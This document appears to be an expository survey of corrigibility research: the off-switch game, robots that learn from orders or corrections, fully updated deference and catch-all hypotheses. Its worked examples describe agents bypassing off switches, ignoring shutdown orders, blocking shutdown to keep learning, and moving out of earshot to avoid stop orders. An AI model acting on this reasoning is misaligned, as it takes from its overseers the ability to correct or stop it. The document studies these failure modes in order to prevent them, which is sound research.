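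*Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that learns an objective from a person's judgments of which of two movements is better. Each answer rules out the objectives that would have ranked the pair the other way, so the set of candidates shrinks with each batch of answers.

The method assumes that the true objective is in the initial set and keeps it only if every answer agrees with it. A single wrong answer removes it permanently, which is a serious weakness when people make mistakes. Xie and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a popular method lost 20% of its performance when 10% of the answers were wrong.

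Their solution is to rule out fewer candidates. The designer sets a number γ, the largest share of a batch's answers that might be wrong. With γ at 0.2 and a batch of ten, the method allows for two wrong answers, so a candidate that agrees with at least eight can stay, and the method doesn't have to identify which answers are wrong. In simulated walking and object-handling tasks, it performed at least as well as existing methods when all answers were correct and much better when many were wrong.

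Xie and colleagues define a wrong answer as one that conflicts with the true objective, and they attribute such answers to mistakes, malicious interference or pairs that are hard to tell apart. The method assumes that the true objective is in the set, so a conflict can't count as evidence that something is missing from it. Suppose the woman with the cup ranks the movements in each of ten pairs by how much room they leave her, and "stay near the table" happens to agree with eight of her answers. The method keeps that objective and treats the other two answers as possible errors, although she answered all ten correctly.

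If every candidate disagreed with at least three of her answers, all would be ruled out, and the designer would know that something was wrong. Raising γ to 0.3 might bring some candidates back, and so might adding an objective based on her distance from the arm. The designer couldn't tell from her ten answers which change was right.

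## Does learning from corrections make an agent accept them?

An agent that learns from corrections has a reason to accept them only while it expects the person's decisions to be better than its own. It may stop expecting this if its objective space is missing a feature. This made no difference in the experiments with pushes, because the arm yielded to every push. Other agents can refuse an order or block their off switch, and researchers have studied that choice mainly with small mathematical games.

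### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that is considering an action on a person's behalf but isn't sure she would like it. The robot tries to maximise value for her. She knows what the action is worth, but the robot has only probabilities. It can act at once, bypassing its off switch, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off.

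Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot waits and the person always allows a good action and stops a bad one, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The result depends on the robot treating her decision as evidence about the action's value. If the robot treated being switched off as a random event, it would gain nothing by waiting.

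People make mistakes, of course. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extend the calculation to any belief and any pattern of human error:

value of waiting = P(good) × P(allow | good) × gain − P(bad) × P(allow | bad) × loss

If the person makes the wrong choice 10% of the time, waiting is worth 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 10 = 5. Waiting remains the best option until she is wrong 40% of the time.

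### How a missing feature removes the incentive

Now suppose the action is to carry a cup along its usual route. This is worth +10 when the woman is sitting out of the way and −10 when she is close to the route. A robot with no feature for her distance can't tell these cases apart. If it has learned the average value and applies it to every trip, it is certain that the action is worth 2.

The robot also expects her to stop it by mistake 10% of the time. It calculates that waiting is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so it acts at once. Waiting is actually still worth 5, because she knows where she is sitting.

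| What the robot believes about the action | Human error rate | Act at once | Wait | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 or −10, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 | 0% | 2 | 6 | Wait |
| +10 or −10, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 | 10% | 2 | 5 | Wait |
| +10 or −10, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 | 50% | 2 | 1 | Act |
| Exactly 2 | 0% | 2 | 2 | Either |
| Exactly 2 | 10% | 2 | 1.8 | Act |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general version of the last two rows: a robot that is certain of an action's value has no reason to wait unless the person never makes the wrong choice. They also derive a formula for a robot whose belief follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the next best option is

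Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| P(override)

where π′ is how steeply the person's probability of allowing the action rises with its value, and an override is any decision that goes against the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of her knowledge, and the second is what the robot would lose if her overrides were random. A certain robot has σ² = 0, so only the loss remains. In the cup example, it is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, the difference between acting and waiting.

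Sometimes a robot should bypass a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the child an off switch. They also warn against making robots as uncertain as possible. In their simulations, a robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. More uncertainty gave it a stronger incentive to wait but made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

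According to a summary in *The Veto Variable* (2026), an agent will defer to humans only if its uncertainty about its objective is calibrated and it regards their interventions as sufficiently rational. A feature missing from its objective space can leave that uncertainty miscalibrated even when the agent's calculations are correct by its own standards. Hudson points out that the agent must also already be trying to maximise the person's utility, and getting it to do so is an unsolved problem.

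### Orders that no objective can justify

The off-switch game takes the robot's uncertainty as given. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a robot that learns from a series of orders. In each round, the person orders one of several actions. The robot estimates the weights θ from all her orders so far and takes the action that scores highest under that estimate, even if she ordered a different one.

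Milli and colleagues compare a robot that infers what a person wants from her orders with one that always obeys. If the ideal inferring robot has the right features and the right model of the person, it does at least as well on average as the obedient robot, and better if the person sometimes makes mistakes. But it can gain this advantage only by disobeying some orders. As it learns, it eventually follows only the orders that are best for the person.

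Milli and colleagues and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues both use β for the temperature, not the inverse temperature. A high β in their papers therefore means a more random person, the reverse of its meaning in the work on situational confidence. Milli and colleagues set β to 2 in their simulations, which corresponds to an inverse temperature of 0.5.

A robot that lacks a feature may refuse good orders. Milli and colleagues prove that an inferring robot never follows an order that isn't the best action under any θ in its objective space. They give an example with two features and three actions with feature values (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). The third action is best if the sum of the two weights is positive, and the first is best if it is negative. The robot therefore never chooses the middle action, even if the person orders it. If the middle action is to stop, which might well leave both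 features at zero, the robot never stops on request.

Missing features cause such refusals for a geometric reason. Each action is a point whose coordinates are its feature values. The weights define a direction, and the best action is the point farthest in that direction, so only the corners of the cloud of points can be best. The simulations used ten actions with ten random features, which makes every point a corner, so each order is best under some set of weights. If the robot knows only one of the features, the points lie on a line and only the two ends are corners, so it refuses at least eight of the ten possible orders.

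The simulations showed the same tendency. Robots with missing features were less obedient than they should have been and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features were more obedient than robots with the exact list, but they eventually reached the maximum advantage. Milli and colleagues conclude that having too many features is far better than having too few.

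The way the robot estimates θ also affects its obedience. The maximum likelihood estimate is the θ that makes the person's orders most probable. A robot that uses this estimate follows her first order whenever some θ could justify it, as long as the limit on the size of the weights is high enough. No other robot that infers θ is more obedient to the first order. A robot that averages over its posterior may refuse even a justifiable first order, because its prior can outweigh the evidence from a single order.

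### A detector that makes the robot more obedient

Milli and colleagues use this property to detect missing features. Their robot obeys the first ten orders unconditionally. For each order, it then computes the maximum likelihood estimate from that order alone and checks whether it would have followed the order. If the share of orders it would have followed is clearly below one, its list of features is probably incomplete, and it obeys all later orders. Otherwise it starts to act on its own estimate. In simulations, this robot earned more reward than the ordinary maximum likelihood robot when features were missing and did just as well when none were.

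This robot obeys when the fit is poor, unlike one that discards corrections it can't explain. Its initial period of obedience also lets it collect evidence before it can refuse anything.

The test can fail to detect a missing feature, though. Ten random points are all corners in nine dimensions as well as in ten. With ten actions, a robot that knows nine features would therefore pass whatever the person ordered, even if she cared most about the missing tenth feature. A long list of features can hide the omission, much as it can make every push look efficient. The robot also runs the test only once. If the woman with the cup sits out of the way for the first ten orders and moves closer later, the test comes too early to detect the problem.

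Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, identifies another weakness. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game, in which a robot tries to maximise a reward that only the person knows.) Suppose the person repeatedly chooses the better of two actions, but a programming error makes the robot treat the two as one. The robot predicts her choice perfectly and passes the test, but when it starts acting on its own, it always carries out the worse action. If the better action was to shut down, the robot ignores shutdown orders indefinitely.

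### When an order changes nothing

Carey's main examples concern errors in the reward function. The person has a hidden preference θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to her, so it yields 2 if θ = 0 and −50 if θ = 1. A safe action always yields 1. In 10% of cases, a sign error makes the robot calculate the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ.

The faulty robot expects the risky action to be worth 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the person orders and however certain it is about θ. The sign error and θ = 1 occur together in 5% of cases, and the resulting loss of 50 lowers the average result by 2.5. The other cases can't make up for this because no outcome is worth more than 2.

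Adding a shutdown order doesn't help, because the faulty robot prefers to continue under both values of θ. The person could send the clearest possible signal about θ without changing what the robot does. Carey then tries several repairs:

- **A hard-coded response to the shutdown order.** The person first orders the safe action and then orders a shutdown if the robot disobeys. This yields 1 with a working robot and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average.
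- **The same response, but the robot can avoid the place where the order works.** The faulty robot goes around it, and the loss of 50 returns.
- **A large reward for shutting down.** The working robot shuts down too, so it produces nothing.
- **Compensation for shutting down, equal to what the robot expects from continuing.** This works if avoiding the button costs the robot a little but fails if avoiding it brings even a small gain.

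Carey doesn't dispute the theorems about ideal robots, but objects that people need a shutdown button precisely when something else has gone wrong, so the button shouldn't depend on a correct prior, reward function and list of actions. Carey recommends a small module, simple enough to verify, that can override the rest of the system, and an incentive for the system to keep that module.

In this game, a robot that estimated its confidence by measuring fit would quickly notice that the fit was poor. The robot assumes that the person chooses the best action at least 99% of the time and otherwise picks at random. Under the faulty reward function, a shutdown order is a mistake for both values of θ, so it is more than 100 times as likely if she always picks at random as it is under the robot's assumption. But if the robot noticed the poor fit and then discarded the order and carried on, the person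 would still lose 50.

### More rounds, more mistakes and the price of asking

The original off-switch game lasts one round, so a robot that shuts down gives up only one action. Suppose the game has 50 rounds and the robot has two possible actions, each equally likely to be worth +1 or −1 per round. It proposes the first, and the person orders it to shut down, so the robot learns that the first action is bad. If it stays on and proposes the second action in the next round, it has an even chance of earning 1 in each of the remaining 49 rounds. Staying on is worth 24.5 on average and shutting down is worth 0, so the robot ignores the order.

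Part of the problem is that the person can only approve an action or shut the robot down. If she can also reply "not this one", she has no reason to order a shutdown while the second action is worth trying. The robot can then take a shutdown order to mean that it has nothing useful left to do.

This solution works only if she rarely confuses the two replies. Suppose she orders a shutdown by mistake in 10% of the cases where she should have said "not this one". After a shutdown order, the second action still has about a 9% chance of being good. If the robot expects her to judge the next proposal correctly, staying on is worth about 4.5, so the robot again ignores the order. In the one-round game, waiting was clearly the best option at the same error rate.

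Asking also takes people's time. Suppose the robot with the cup knows that a trip is worth +10 with probability 0.95 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 9, and asking a person who always decides correctly is worth 9.5. If interrupting her lowers that value by 1, the robot should act without asking. It might still obey an order to stop, but it no longer gives her the chance to object beforehand. A robot that asked before every small movement would be safer but nearly useless. *The Oversight Game* (2025) focuses on this problem and models when to use limited human oversight, without requiring the agent to infer what people want.

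### When the robot knows something the person doesn't

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) keeps the single round and free feedback but drops the assumption that the person knows everything the robot knows. In its main example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version its code is written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

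| Operating system | Value of running old code | Value of running new code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person must decide without knowing which code the assistant has. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she stops it. On version 2.0, it is worth 2, so she allows it. The average result is 1.

The assistant does best by running old code immediately and asking only about new code. The person can then infer that the code is new whenever the assistant asks, and she approves it only on version 2.0. The average result rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. So even when the assistant has the right objective and the person is perfectly rational, the assistant sometimes does better by acting without asking her.

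Giving the person more information can make the assistant defer to her less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always defers if she can see only the first digit of the version number. If she can see the whole number, the best strategy is for the assistant to run one type of code without asking. The average result still improves, from 1 to 4/3. Garber and colleagues also construct cases in which the assistant defers less when it has less information, or when it can send the person one more possible message.

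Always waiting is optimal if the assistant knows nothing relevant that the person doesn't, or if it can tell her everything it has observed. The assistant in the file example bypasses the person because doing so actually helps her. The robot with the cup is missing a feature, so its action only appears to help her when judged by its own objectives. She may not be able to distinguish these cases if she sees only that a robot acted without asking.

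### The signal comes after the correction

Situational confidence can't give the robot a reason to wait for its first correction. Bobu and colleagues' algorithm for corrections calculates this confidence, β̂, only after the robot senses a push. In the off-switch game, the robot decides whether to wait before the person does anything. If it bypasses her, she can't correct it, and its confidence doesn't fall.

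The robot that is certain a trip with the cup is worth 2 expects the woman to stop it only 10% of the time. If it waited, she would stop it on 42% of trips, 36% because she was too close to the route and 6% by mistake. Over 20 trips, that is about eight stops instead of the expected two. An error rate of 10% would produce eight or more stops in only about one in 2,400 such series, so the robot would have strong evidence that its model was wrong.

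The robot estimates that it would lose only 20 × 0.2 = 4 by waiting 20 times. But a robot that is certain it has the right objective sees no benefit in collecting this evidence, so it never waits and its mistake goes undiscovered.

People's other behaviour could provide a signal sooner. The quadcopter described earlier updated its confidence after every step a pedestrian took, without waiting for anyone to correct it. A robot arm might notice that the woman leans away whenever the cup passes. This would help only if the robot had a model of how people behave around it and treated a poor fit as a reason to ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn, however, that a robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs from those sources and then decide for itself.

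An earlier correction can also provide a warning for later decisions. What the robot does with the warning depends on how it interprets a low β. Suppose it uses its estimate of β in the off-switch game, where the person allows an action of value U with probability

P(allow) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βU))

For the action worth +10 or −10, a β of 0.22 corresponds to an error rate of 10%, and waiting is worth 5. If an unexplained push lowers the robot's estimate of β to 0.04, the error rate rises to just over 40% and waiting is worth slightly less than acting. At β = 0, the robot expects her to be wrong half the time, and waiting is worth only 1.

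If the robot takes a low β to mean that the person is unreliable, as in the off-switch game, a correction it can't explain makes it less willing to let her decide. If it takes the same estimate to mean that its own objectives are incomplete, it has a reason to rely on her more.

### Discarding the lesson but obeying the order

A robot arm that discards an unexplained push still yields to it, but an agent that discards an order to stop disobeys it. A rule that separates learning from obeying would prevent this. If the agent can't explain an order to stop, it should leave its weights unchanged but stop anyway, and stay stopped until the person tells it to continue. Low confidence would then reduce how much the agent learns from the order, but the agent would still obey. The agent could also ask for approval more often until it can explain the person's corrections again.

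*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) makes a similar separation in its model of shutdown. The person's message contains a shutdown instruction and her preferences over the agent's other actions, and neither may depend on the other.

Whether an agent should obey depends on how often unexplained orders are right. Suppose that stopping is worth 0, and that continuing is worth 2 if the person gave the order by mistake and −10 if she had a reason the agent can't represent. If q is the probability that she had such a reason, continuing is worth 2 − 12q, so the agent should stop if q is greater than one sixth. If the possible loss is 50, as in Carey's game, it should stop if q is greater than about 4%.

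The agent can't make this calculation with its own objectives, because none of them assigns the action a value of −10 or −50. The designer has to choose the rule in advance. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) gives a more optimistic account of agents that care what people want. A shutdown request may change such an agent's beliefs about what will happen if it stays on, and many agents would prefer to shut down if they took the request as a sign of a possible catastrophe. An agent that attributes the request to human error wouldn't change its beliefs in this way.

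The rule should cover only orders to stop. A robot that obeyed every order it couldn't explain would pour coffee on a laptop if someone told it to. Stopping can also be dangerous, for example if a child orders a car to stop on a motorway, so the designer must decide who may give the order and how to stop safely.

#### Keeping the channel open beforehand

An agent that obeys the orders it receives may still prevent people from giving them. Carey's robot, for example, avoided the place where its hard-coded response applied. An agent therefore also needs a reason to let people give it orders that doesn't depend on how much it values their advice.

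*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2026) gives the agent five separate goals. In order of priority, they are to wait for the person's approval, preserve access to the off switch, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects, and do the task. Their weights differ enough that no gain on the task can outweigh the four safety goals.

The first goal gives +1 for waiting and −1 for acting without approval. Suppose the task is worth between −10 and 10 and has a weight of 1, while the first goal has a weight of 11. Leaving aside the three goals in between, the robot that is certain a trip is worth 2 now values acting at 2 − 11 = −9 and waiting at 1.8 + 11 = 12.8. It waits even though it still expects the woman's decision to make the result slightly worse. A missing feature may distort its estimate of the task's worth, but it can't reverse this choice while the estimate stays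 between −10 and 10.

Nayebi proves that the optimal agent in the one-round game always waits, regardless of what each side knows or how often the person errs. Always waiting avoids the effects that Garber and colleagues found, but it loses the gain from running old code without asking. If the agent must learn the goals from data, the proven upper bound on its probability of failure rises in proportion to the errors in what it learned.

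Waiting for approval doesn't guarantee a good result. Nayebi shows that an agent can meet the conditions for corrigibility and still do harm on average. The proof that people benefit assumes that they stop the agent whenever they should. The agent must also recognise when it is being told to stop. If it confuses that order with another, as in Carey's example of the two merged actions, it can carry on even when obedience is its highest priority.

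## Can doubt about every listed objective keep an agent deferential?

Some researchers have hoped for an agent that accepts correction because it doubts its own idea of what people want, rather than because it follows a fixed rule such as stopping whenever the right person gives the order. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that an agent that defers only because it is uncertain will stop deferring once it has learned all it expects to learn, and that it may resist shutdown well before then. This is the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) includes an exchange about it between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, who leads the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which studies agents that learn their objectives from people.

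### Why an agent that expects to learn may resist now

Suppose an AI system has three candidate objectives, each with a probability of one third, and believes that people know which one is right. It starts to pursue the first, and its operators try to switch it off. The system concludes that the first objective is wrong, which leaves the other two at one half each.

The result is worth 100 if the system achieves the right objective and 0 if it achieves the wrong one. People working without the system would get a result worth 60, because they know the right objective but are less capable. If the system first found out which objective is right, doing so would lower the value of its result by 5.

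| Option | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Pursue one of the two remaining objectives | 50 |
| Divide its effort equally between them | 50 |
| Allow the shutdown | 60 |
| Block the shutdown, find out which objective is right, then pursue it | 95 |

Without the option in the last row, the system allows the shutdown, and its reason to do so gets stronger as the number of candidate objectives grows. With 100 equally likely objectives left, a guess would be worth only 1 on average. But once that option is available, a long list of candidates doesn't keep the system deferential, because it expects to eliminate the wrong ones.

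The system can resist before it finishes learning, because it can already calculate that staying on is worth 95 and shutting down is worth 60. Yudkowsky's argument draws on the fact that a Bayesian agent can't expect its beliefs to move in a particular direction. If the system can predict that it will want to act without interference after seeing all the evidence, that prediction should influence what it does now.

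A designer might try to prevent this by making the system believe that it can't learn the objective by watching people. That would also remove its reason to defer, which was its belief that people's actions depend on which objective is right. This same dependence lets it learn from watching them. Without it, the system would treat its remaining doubt as permanent and maximise the average of its candidate objectives, as if that average were a fixed objective.

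The danger is greatest when the right objective isn't on the list. The system may then calculate that staying on is worth 95 when it is worth nothing to people. People might want to change its prior or its learning rule, but the system would evaluate that change using its current rule and predict a worse result.

The value of 60 for shutting down may be too low, since people would probably repair the system and restart it. If they could achieve 98 with the repaired version, shutting down would again be the best option. The system would expect that result only if it thought the repaired version would find the right objective more easily or reliably than it could itself. If it considers its list of objectives complete, it has little reason to think so.

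### Is the problem just a bad prior?

Russell objects that a system can become certain of a very bad objective only if its designers gave the better ones a probability of zero. With a broad prior, it would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing while its beliefs converge. Even if the prior excluded the exact true objective, one that gave people 99.9% of the possible value would probably still leave them far better off than they could be unaided.

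Russell also applies the off-switch game to the option of staying on to observe. Unless the system is sure that people would allow this, it should announce its plan and let them decide. But a system that is confident its observing is harmless and expects people to forbid it by mistake 10% of the time would observe without asking, like the confident robot in that game.

Yudkowsky replies that a system stops exploring when it no longer expects to find enough evidence to justify looking, which can happen long before it is certain. He also expects any learning rule that people can currently state to settle on an average far from human values.

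Russell and Yudkowsky agree more about the value of learning rules. Russell compares a learning rule to an algorithm for square roots, arguing that writing one and proving it correct is progress even though the algorithm isn't itself the answer to any particular problem. Yudkowsky accepts that a rule for learning human preferences is probably much simpler than a full description of them. But in his view, even a perfect rule would produce a system that acts well and can't be switched off. A commenter on *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* considers that outcome acceptable if the system's distribution over objectives is good enough, and calls such a system "aligned but not corrigible".

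Another defence of uncertainty assumes that the true objective has a positive prior probability. A system that blocks its shutdown does so because it expects to do better than people would. If it is right, blocking the shutdown is good by people's own standards, and if not, the fault is a mistaken belief, which would endanger almost any design. Fully updated deference would then combine two familiar problems, a bad prior and the difficulty of keeping a capable system's beliefs accurate.

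This defence does not cover the case that worries Carey, in which the prior is wrong. Uncertainty could still be useful for a limited time if research on human behaviour improved the prior as quickly as AI systems became more capable.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* suggests that the disagreement is about whether a system could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct. A missing feature can produce such a model. Russell's figure of 99.9% provides little reassurance here, because the woman's distance from the cup can change the value of a trip from +10 to −10.

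### How quickly the doubt runs out

An agent that is uncertain about its objective may act on the average of the candidate objectives. *Utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* therefore proposes focusing on expected information gain, which measures how far the agent expects its beliefs to change, instead of uncertainty.

If an agent considers three objectives equally likely, its uncertainty about which is right is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. It can't expect to learn more than that, however long it observes. At 0.1 bits per day, it would reach this limit in about 16 days.

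In principle, a Bayesian agent can reopen a question it has settled. If the sun stopped rising in the east, people would soon revise even their firmest beliefs about it. Some defenders of Bayesian agents argue that about 30 bits of contrary evidence should have a similar effect. An event provides 30 bits if the agent gave it a probability of 2⁻³⁰, or about one in a billion. After such an event, a good reasoner should suspect that it is missing a hypothesis rather than accept the coincidence. If frightened people tried to shut down an AI system for no reason it could identify, the system should look for new objectives that fit both their behaviour and everything it had seen before.

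Bayes' rule can't add these objectives to the list. Philosophers have discussed the same problem in science. Someone who had divided all their confidence among the existing theories of gravity would have had none left for general relativity when Einstein proposed it. An agent therefore needs a separate procedure for inventing hypotheses and assigning them probabilities. It also has to guard against overfitting, since it can always invent a hypothesis that fits past data. One safeguard is to give a new hypothesis no credit for evidence that was available when the agent invented it.

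Even with such a procedure, the agent can stop being open to correction. Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, argues that designers must guarantee in advance that an agent will still understand that it may be flawed as it learns more. An agent that reconsiders only when something surprises it may resist correction the rest of the time. The defenders of Bayesian agents accept that such an agent would eventually stop listening to people who kept changing their minds without good reason, and they think it should. But the agent would judge whether a reason was good, and it might do so using an incomplete list of objectives.

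Gillen compares the task to making someone follow a moral rule even when breaking it seems to give a better result. A person who fully trusts their own calculations has no reason to keep the rule. Similarly, a corrigible agent would have to stay unsure of parts of its own reasoning while becoming confident about many other things. Writing a toy prior in which a particular belief never changes is easy, but building that into a realistic, general-purpose reasoner would be much harder.

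### Adding "none of these" to the list

Yudkowsky suggests that a solution might need a broader space of possible preference frameworks, meaning ways the right objective could depend on what people do and want. Another possibility is for the agent to believe it is so flawed that every conclusion it reaches about its objective will be wrong, even after it takes this belief into account. Shutting down would be the only exception. He compares this to the Death in Damascus puzzle, in which a man must stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, who predicts people's choices extremely well, has told him that whichever city he chooses will be the wrong one. Some nonstandard decision theories can represent the puzzle, but it is unclear whether any of them would make an agent corrigible.

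A much simpler step towards a broader space is to add a catch-all hypothesis that none of the listed objectives is right. The agent can then assign probability to it when all the listed objectives fit the evidence badly.

Suppose the prior odds of the catch-all against the listed objectives are 2⁻²⁰, or about one to a million. In each round, a person may order the agent to stop. The order has a probability of 1/1024 under every listed objective and 1/2 under the catch-all, so each order multiplies the odds in favour of the catch-all by 512, or 2⁹. Three independent orders multiply them by 2²⁷. The result is

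2⁻²⁰ × 2²⁷ = 2⁷ = 128

The odds are now 128 to 1 in favour of the catch-all, a probability of 99.2%. Under the listed objectives, the three orders together had a probability of 2⁻³⁰, or 30 bits of surprise.

The orders must be independent for this to work. If one false alarm caused all three, they count as roughly one order, and the odds remain at about 1 to 2,048. The result also depends on the figure of 1/2, which the designer has to choose because "something else is right" doesn't imply any particular probability for a stop order. If the designer had chosen 1/64, the agent would have needed six orders to favour the catch-all, and with 1/1024, no number of orders would have been enough.

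Another drawback of choosing 1/2 is that the catch-all predicts a stop order in half of all rounds, so each round without an order roughly halves its odds. Even if the odds started equal, 20 such rounds would reduce them to about one in a million. After 100 such rounds, it would take 12 orders to make the catch-all more likely than not.

A better catch-all would make the same predictions as the list in ordinary situations and differ only in unusual ones. Quiet rounds in ordinary situations would then leave its odds unchanged, just as observations of slow-moving objects support Newton's mechanics without counting against relativity. But a designer could specify such a catch-all only by knowing roughly where the list might fail.

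### When the agent blames the person instead

The agent may also consider the hypothesis that its list is right and the person is mistaken. Suppose this hypothesis has prior odds of 2⁻⁵, or 1 to 32, relative to the hypothesis that the list is right and the person is reliable, and that under it each stop order also has a probability of 1/2.

| Stop orders | Catch-all against list | Mistaken person against list | Mistaken person against catch-all |
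|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,048,576 | 1 to 32 | 32,768 to 1 |
| 1 | 1 to 2,048 | 16 to 1 | 32,768 to 1 |
| 2 | 1 to 4 | 8,192 to 1 | 32,768 to 1 |
| 3 | 128 to 1 | 4,194,304 to 1 | 32,768 to 1 |

Human error is 2¹⁵ times as probable as the catch-all, both before the first order and after the third. Both hypotheses predict the orders equally well, so more orders would never change the ratio. After three orders, the probability of the catch-all is only about 0.003%. This is the earlier confusion between a wrong human model and a missing objective, but here the odds make the agent almost certain that the person is wrong.

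To favour the catch-all, the agent needs evidence that it explains better than human error does. If the woman with the cup gives stop orders only when she sits near the robot's route, and keeps doing so after the robot has told her its plans, random mistakes become a less plausible explanation. Suppose each such observation is eight times as likely if she has a reason the robot can't represent as it is if she is making mistakes. Five observations would then make the two hypotheses equally likely, and a sixth would make the catch-all eight times as likely as human error. This calculation requires the catch-all to include the assumption that people's unlisted reasons produce consistent behaviour.

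A designer could also give human error a lower prior than the catch-all. The agent would then defer more readily, including to people who were mistaken. The designer can't tell from the stop orders whether this is the right choice.

### A catch-all doesn't say what to do

Even if the catch-all gets most of the probability, the agent can't use it to choose an action. Each listed objective assigns values to actions, which the agent can average, but the catch-all is only the claim that those values are wrong. If the designer gives every action the same value under the catch-all, that value doesn't affect which action ranks highest, so an agent that is 99.2% sure its list is wrong would still choose the action with the highest average value under the listed objectives.

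The agent therefore needs a separate rule for what to do when the catch-all becomes likely. The simplest rule is to let a person decide once the catch-all's probability passes a threshold, say 50%. This requires assuming that the person will choose better than the agent, which isn't part of the catch-all. The three orders in the example would also fail to trigger the rule if human error were on the list.

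A rule that weighs losses instead of using a threshold has the same difficulty. Suppose that stopping is worth 0 and continuing is worth 2 unless the catch-all is true. If the catch-all has a probability of 0.003%, stopping is better only if continuing when it is true would cause a loss of more than about 65,500. The designer has to supply the size of that loss too.

Another possible rule is to act cautiously, in small and reversible steps. In Gillen's description of MIRI's original idea, a corrigible agent flags anything strange and avoids actions with a large impact. But a measure of impact built from the robot's listed features would have the same gap as its objectives. Under that measure, a trip close to the woman would count as harmless if the cup stayed near the table. A designer could tell the robot to keep its distance from people whenever it doubts its list. That would help the woman,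 but not someone who objected to something the sensors don't register.

Worst-case reasoning replaces the average with the lowest value. The agent chooses the action a that solves

maximise over a: the minimum over θ of U_θ(a)

where U_θ(a) is the value of the action under objective θ. In the following example, the robot gives its two listed objectives equal probability, and the woman is sitting near both routes.

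| Action | "Stay near the table" | "Avoid the laptop" | Average | Worst case | Actual value to the woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual route | +8 | −4 | 2 | −4 | −10 |
| Detour around the laptop | +1 | +1 | 1 | 1 | −10 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot takes the usual route if it maximises average value over the listed objectives, and the detour if it maximises worst-case value. It doesn't stop under either rule, because even the worst case covers only the objectives on the list. If the worst case covered every conceivable objective, every action, including stopping, would look terrible under some objective, and the rule could not distinguish between them. If the designer declared that stopping is safe and that anything else might be worth −10, the robot would never move.

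A milder version calculates an action's average value under each of several probability distributions and uses the lowest result. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* notes that an agent can learn this kind of model, called a lower prevision, from people's choices. A lower prevision would let a designer give the catch-all a range of probabilities instead of a single one, but someone would still have to decide what each action is worth if the catch-all is true.

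### Would the agent keep the rule?

Suppose the agent defers once the catch-all's probability reaches 50%, and human error isn't on its list. After two stop orders, that probability is 20%. A third order would raise it to 99.2% and make the agent defer. The agent has 100 trips left, each worth 2 under the listed objectives, and expects to lose all 200 if it must defer.

It puts the chance of another order in the next round at about 10%:

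0.8 × 1/1024 + 0.2 × 1/2 ≈ 0.10

The expected loss is therefore about 20. If moving out of earshot for that round loses it less than 20, the agent has a reason to do it. It doesn't have to deceive itself or break the rule, because its probability for the catch-all stays at 20% if it hears nothing. It could also gain by raising the threshold or removing the catch-all, if it were able to.

*Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) studies a similar problem in agents that keep a probability distribution over values and update it with new information. If an agent acts on its current values while it learns which values to adopt, it may have a motive to influence what it learns. The agent with 100 trips left has such a motive because it uses only the listed objectives to estimate what it would lose by deferring.

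A theorem by Thornley, summarised in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, makes this difficult to avoid. An agent that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent people from pressing it, and one that prefers it pressed will try to get them to press it. An agent that discriminates between outcomes well enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. The same reasoning applies if a belief activates the rule instead of a button.

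Wängberg and colleagues list two ways to remove the incentive without relying on uncertainty about the objective. A designer can make the agent indifferent by giving both outcomes the same value, or keep it ignorant by preventing it from learning that shutdown is possible. Indifference requires exact compensation, and in Carey's game even a small gain from avoiding the button defeated it. Ignorance conflicts with the purpose of the catch-all, since the agent has to interpret stop orders as evidence about its list.

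*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* proposes giving shutdown instructions lexical priority. The agent first compares actions by whether they follow the instruction and considers the task only to break ties.

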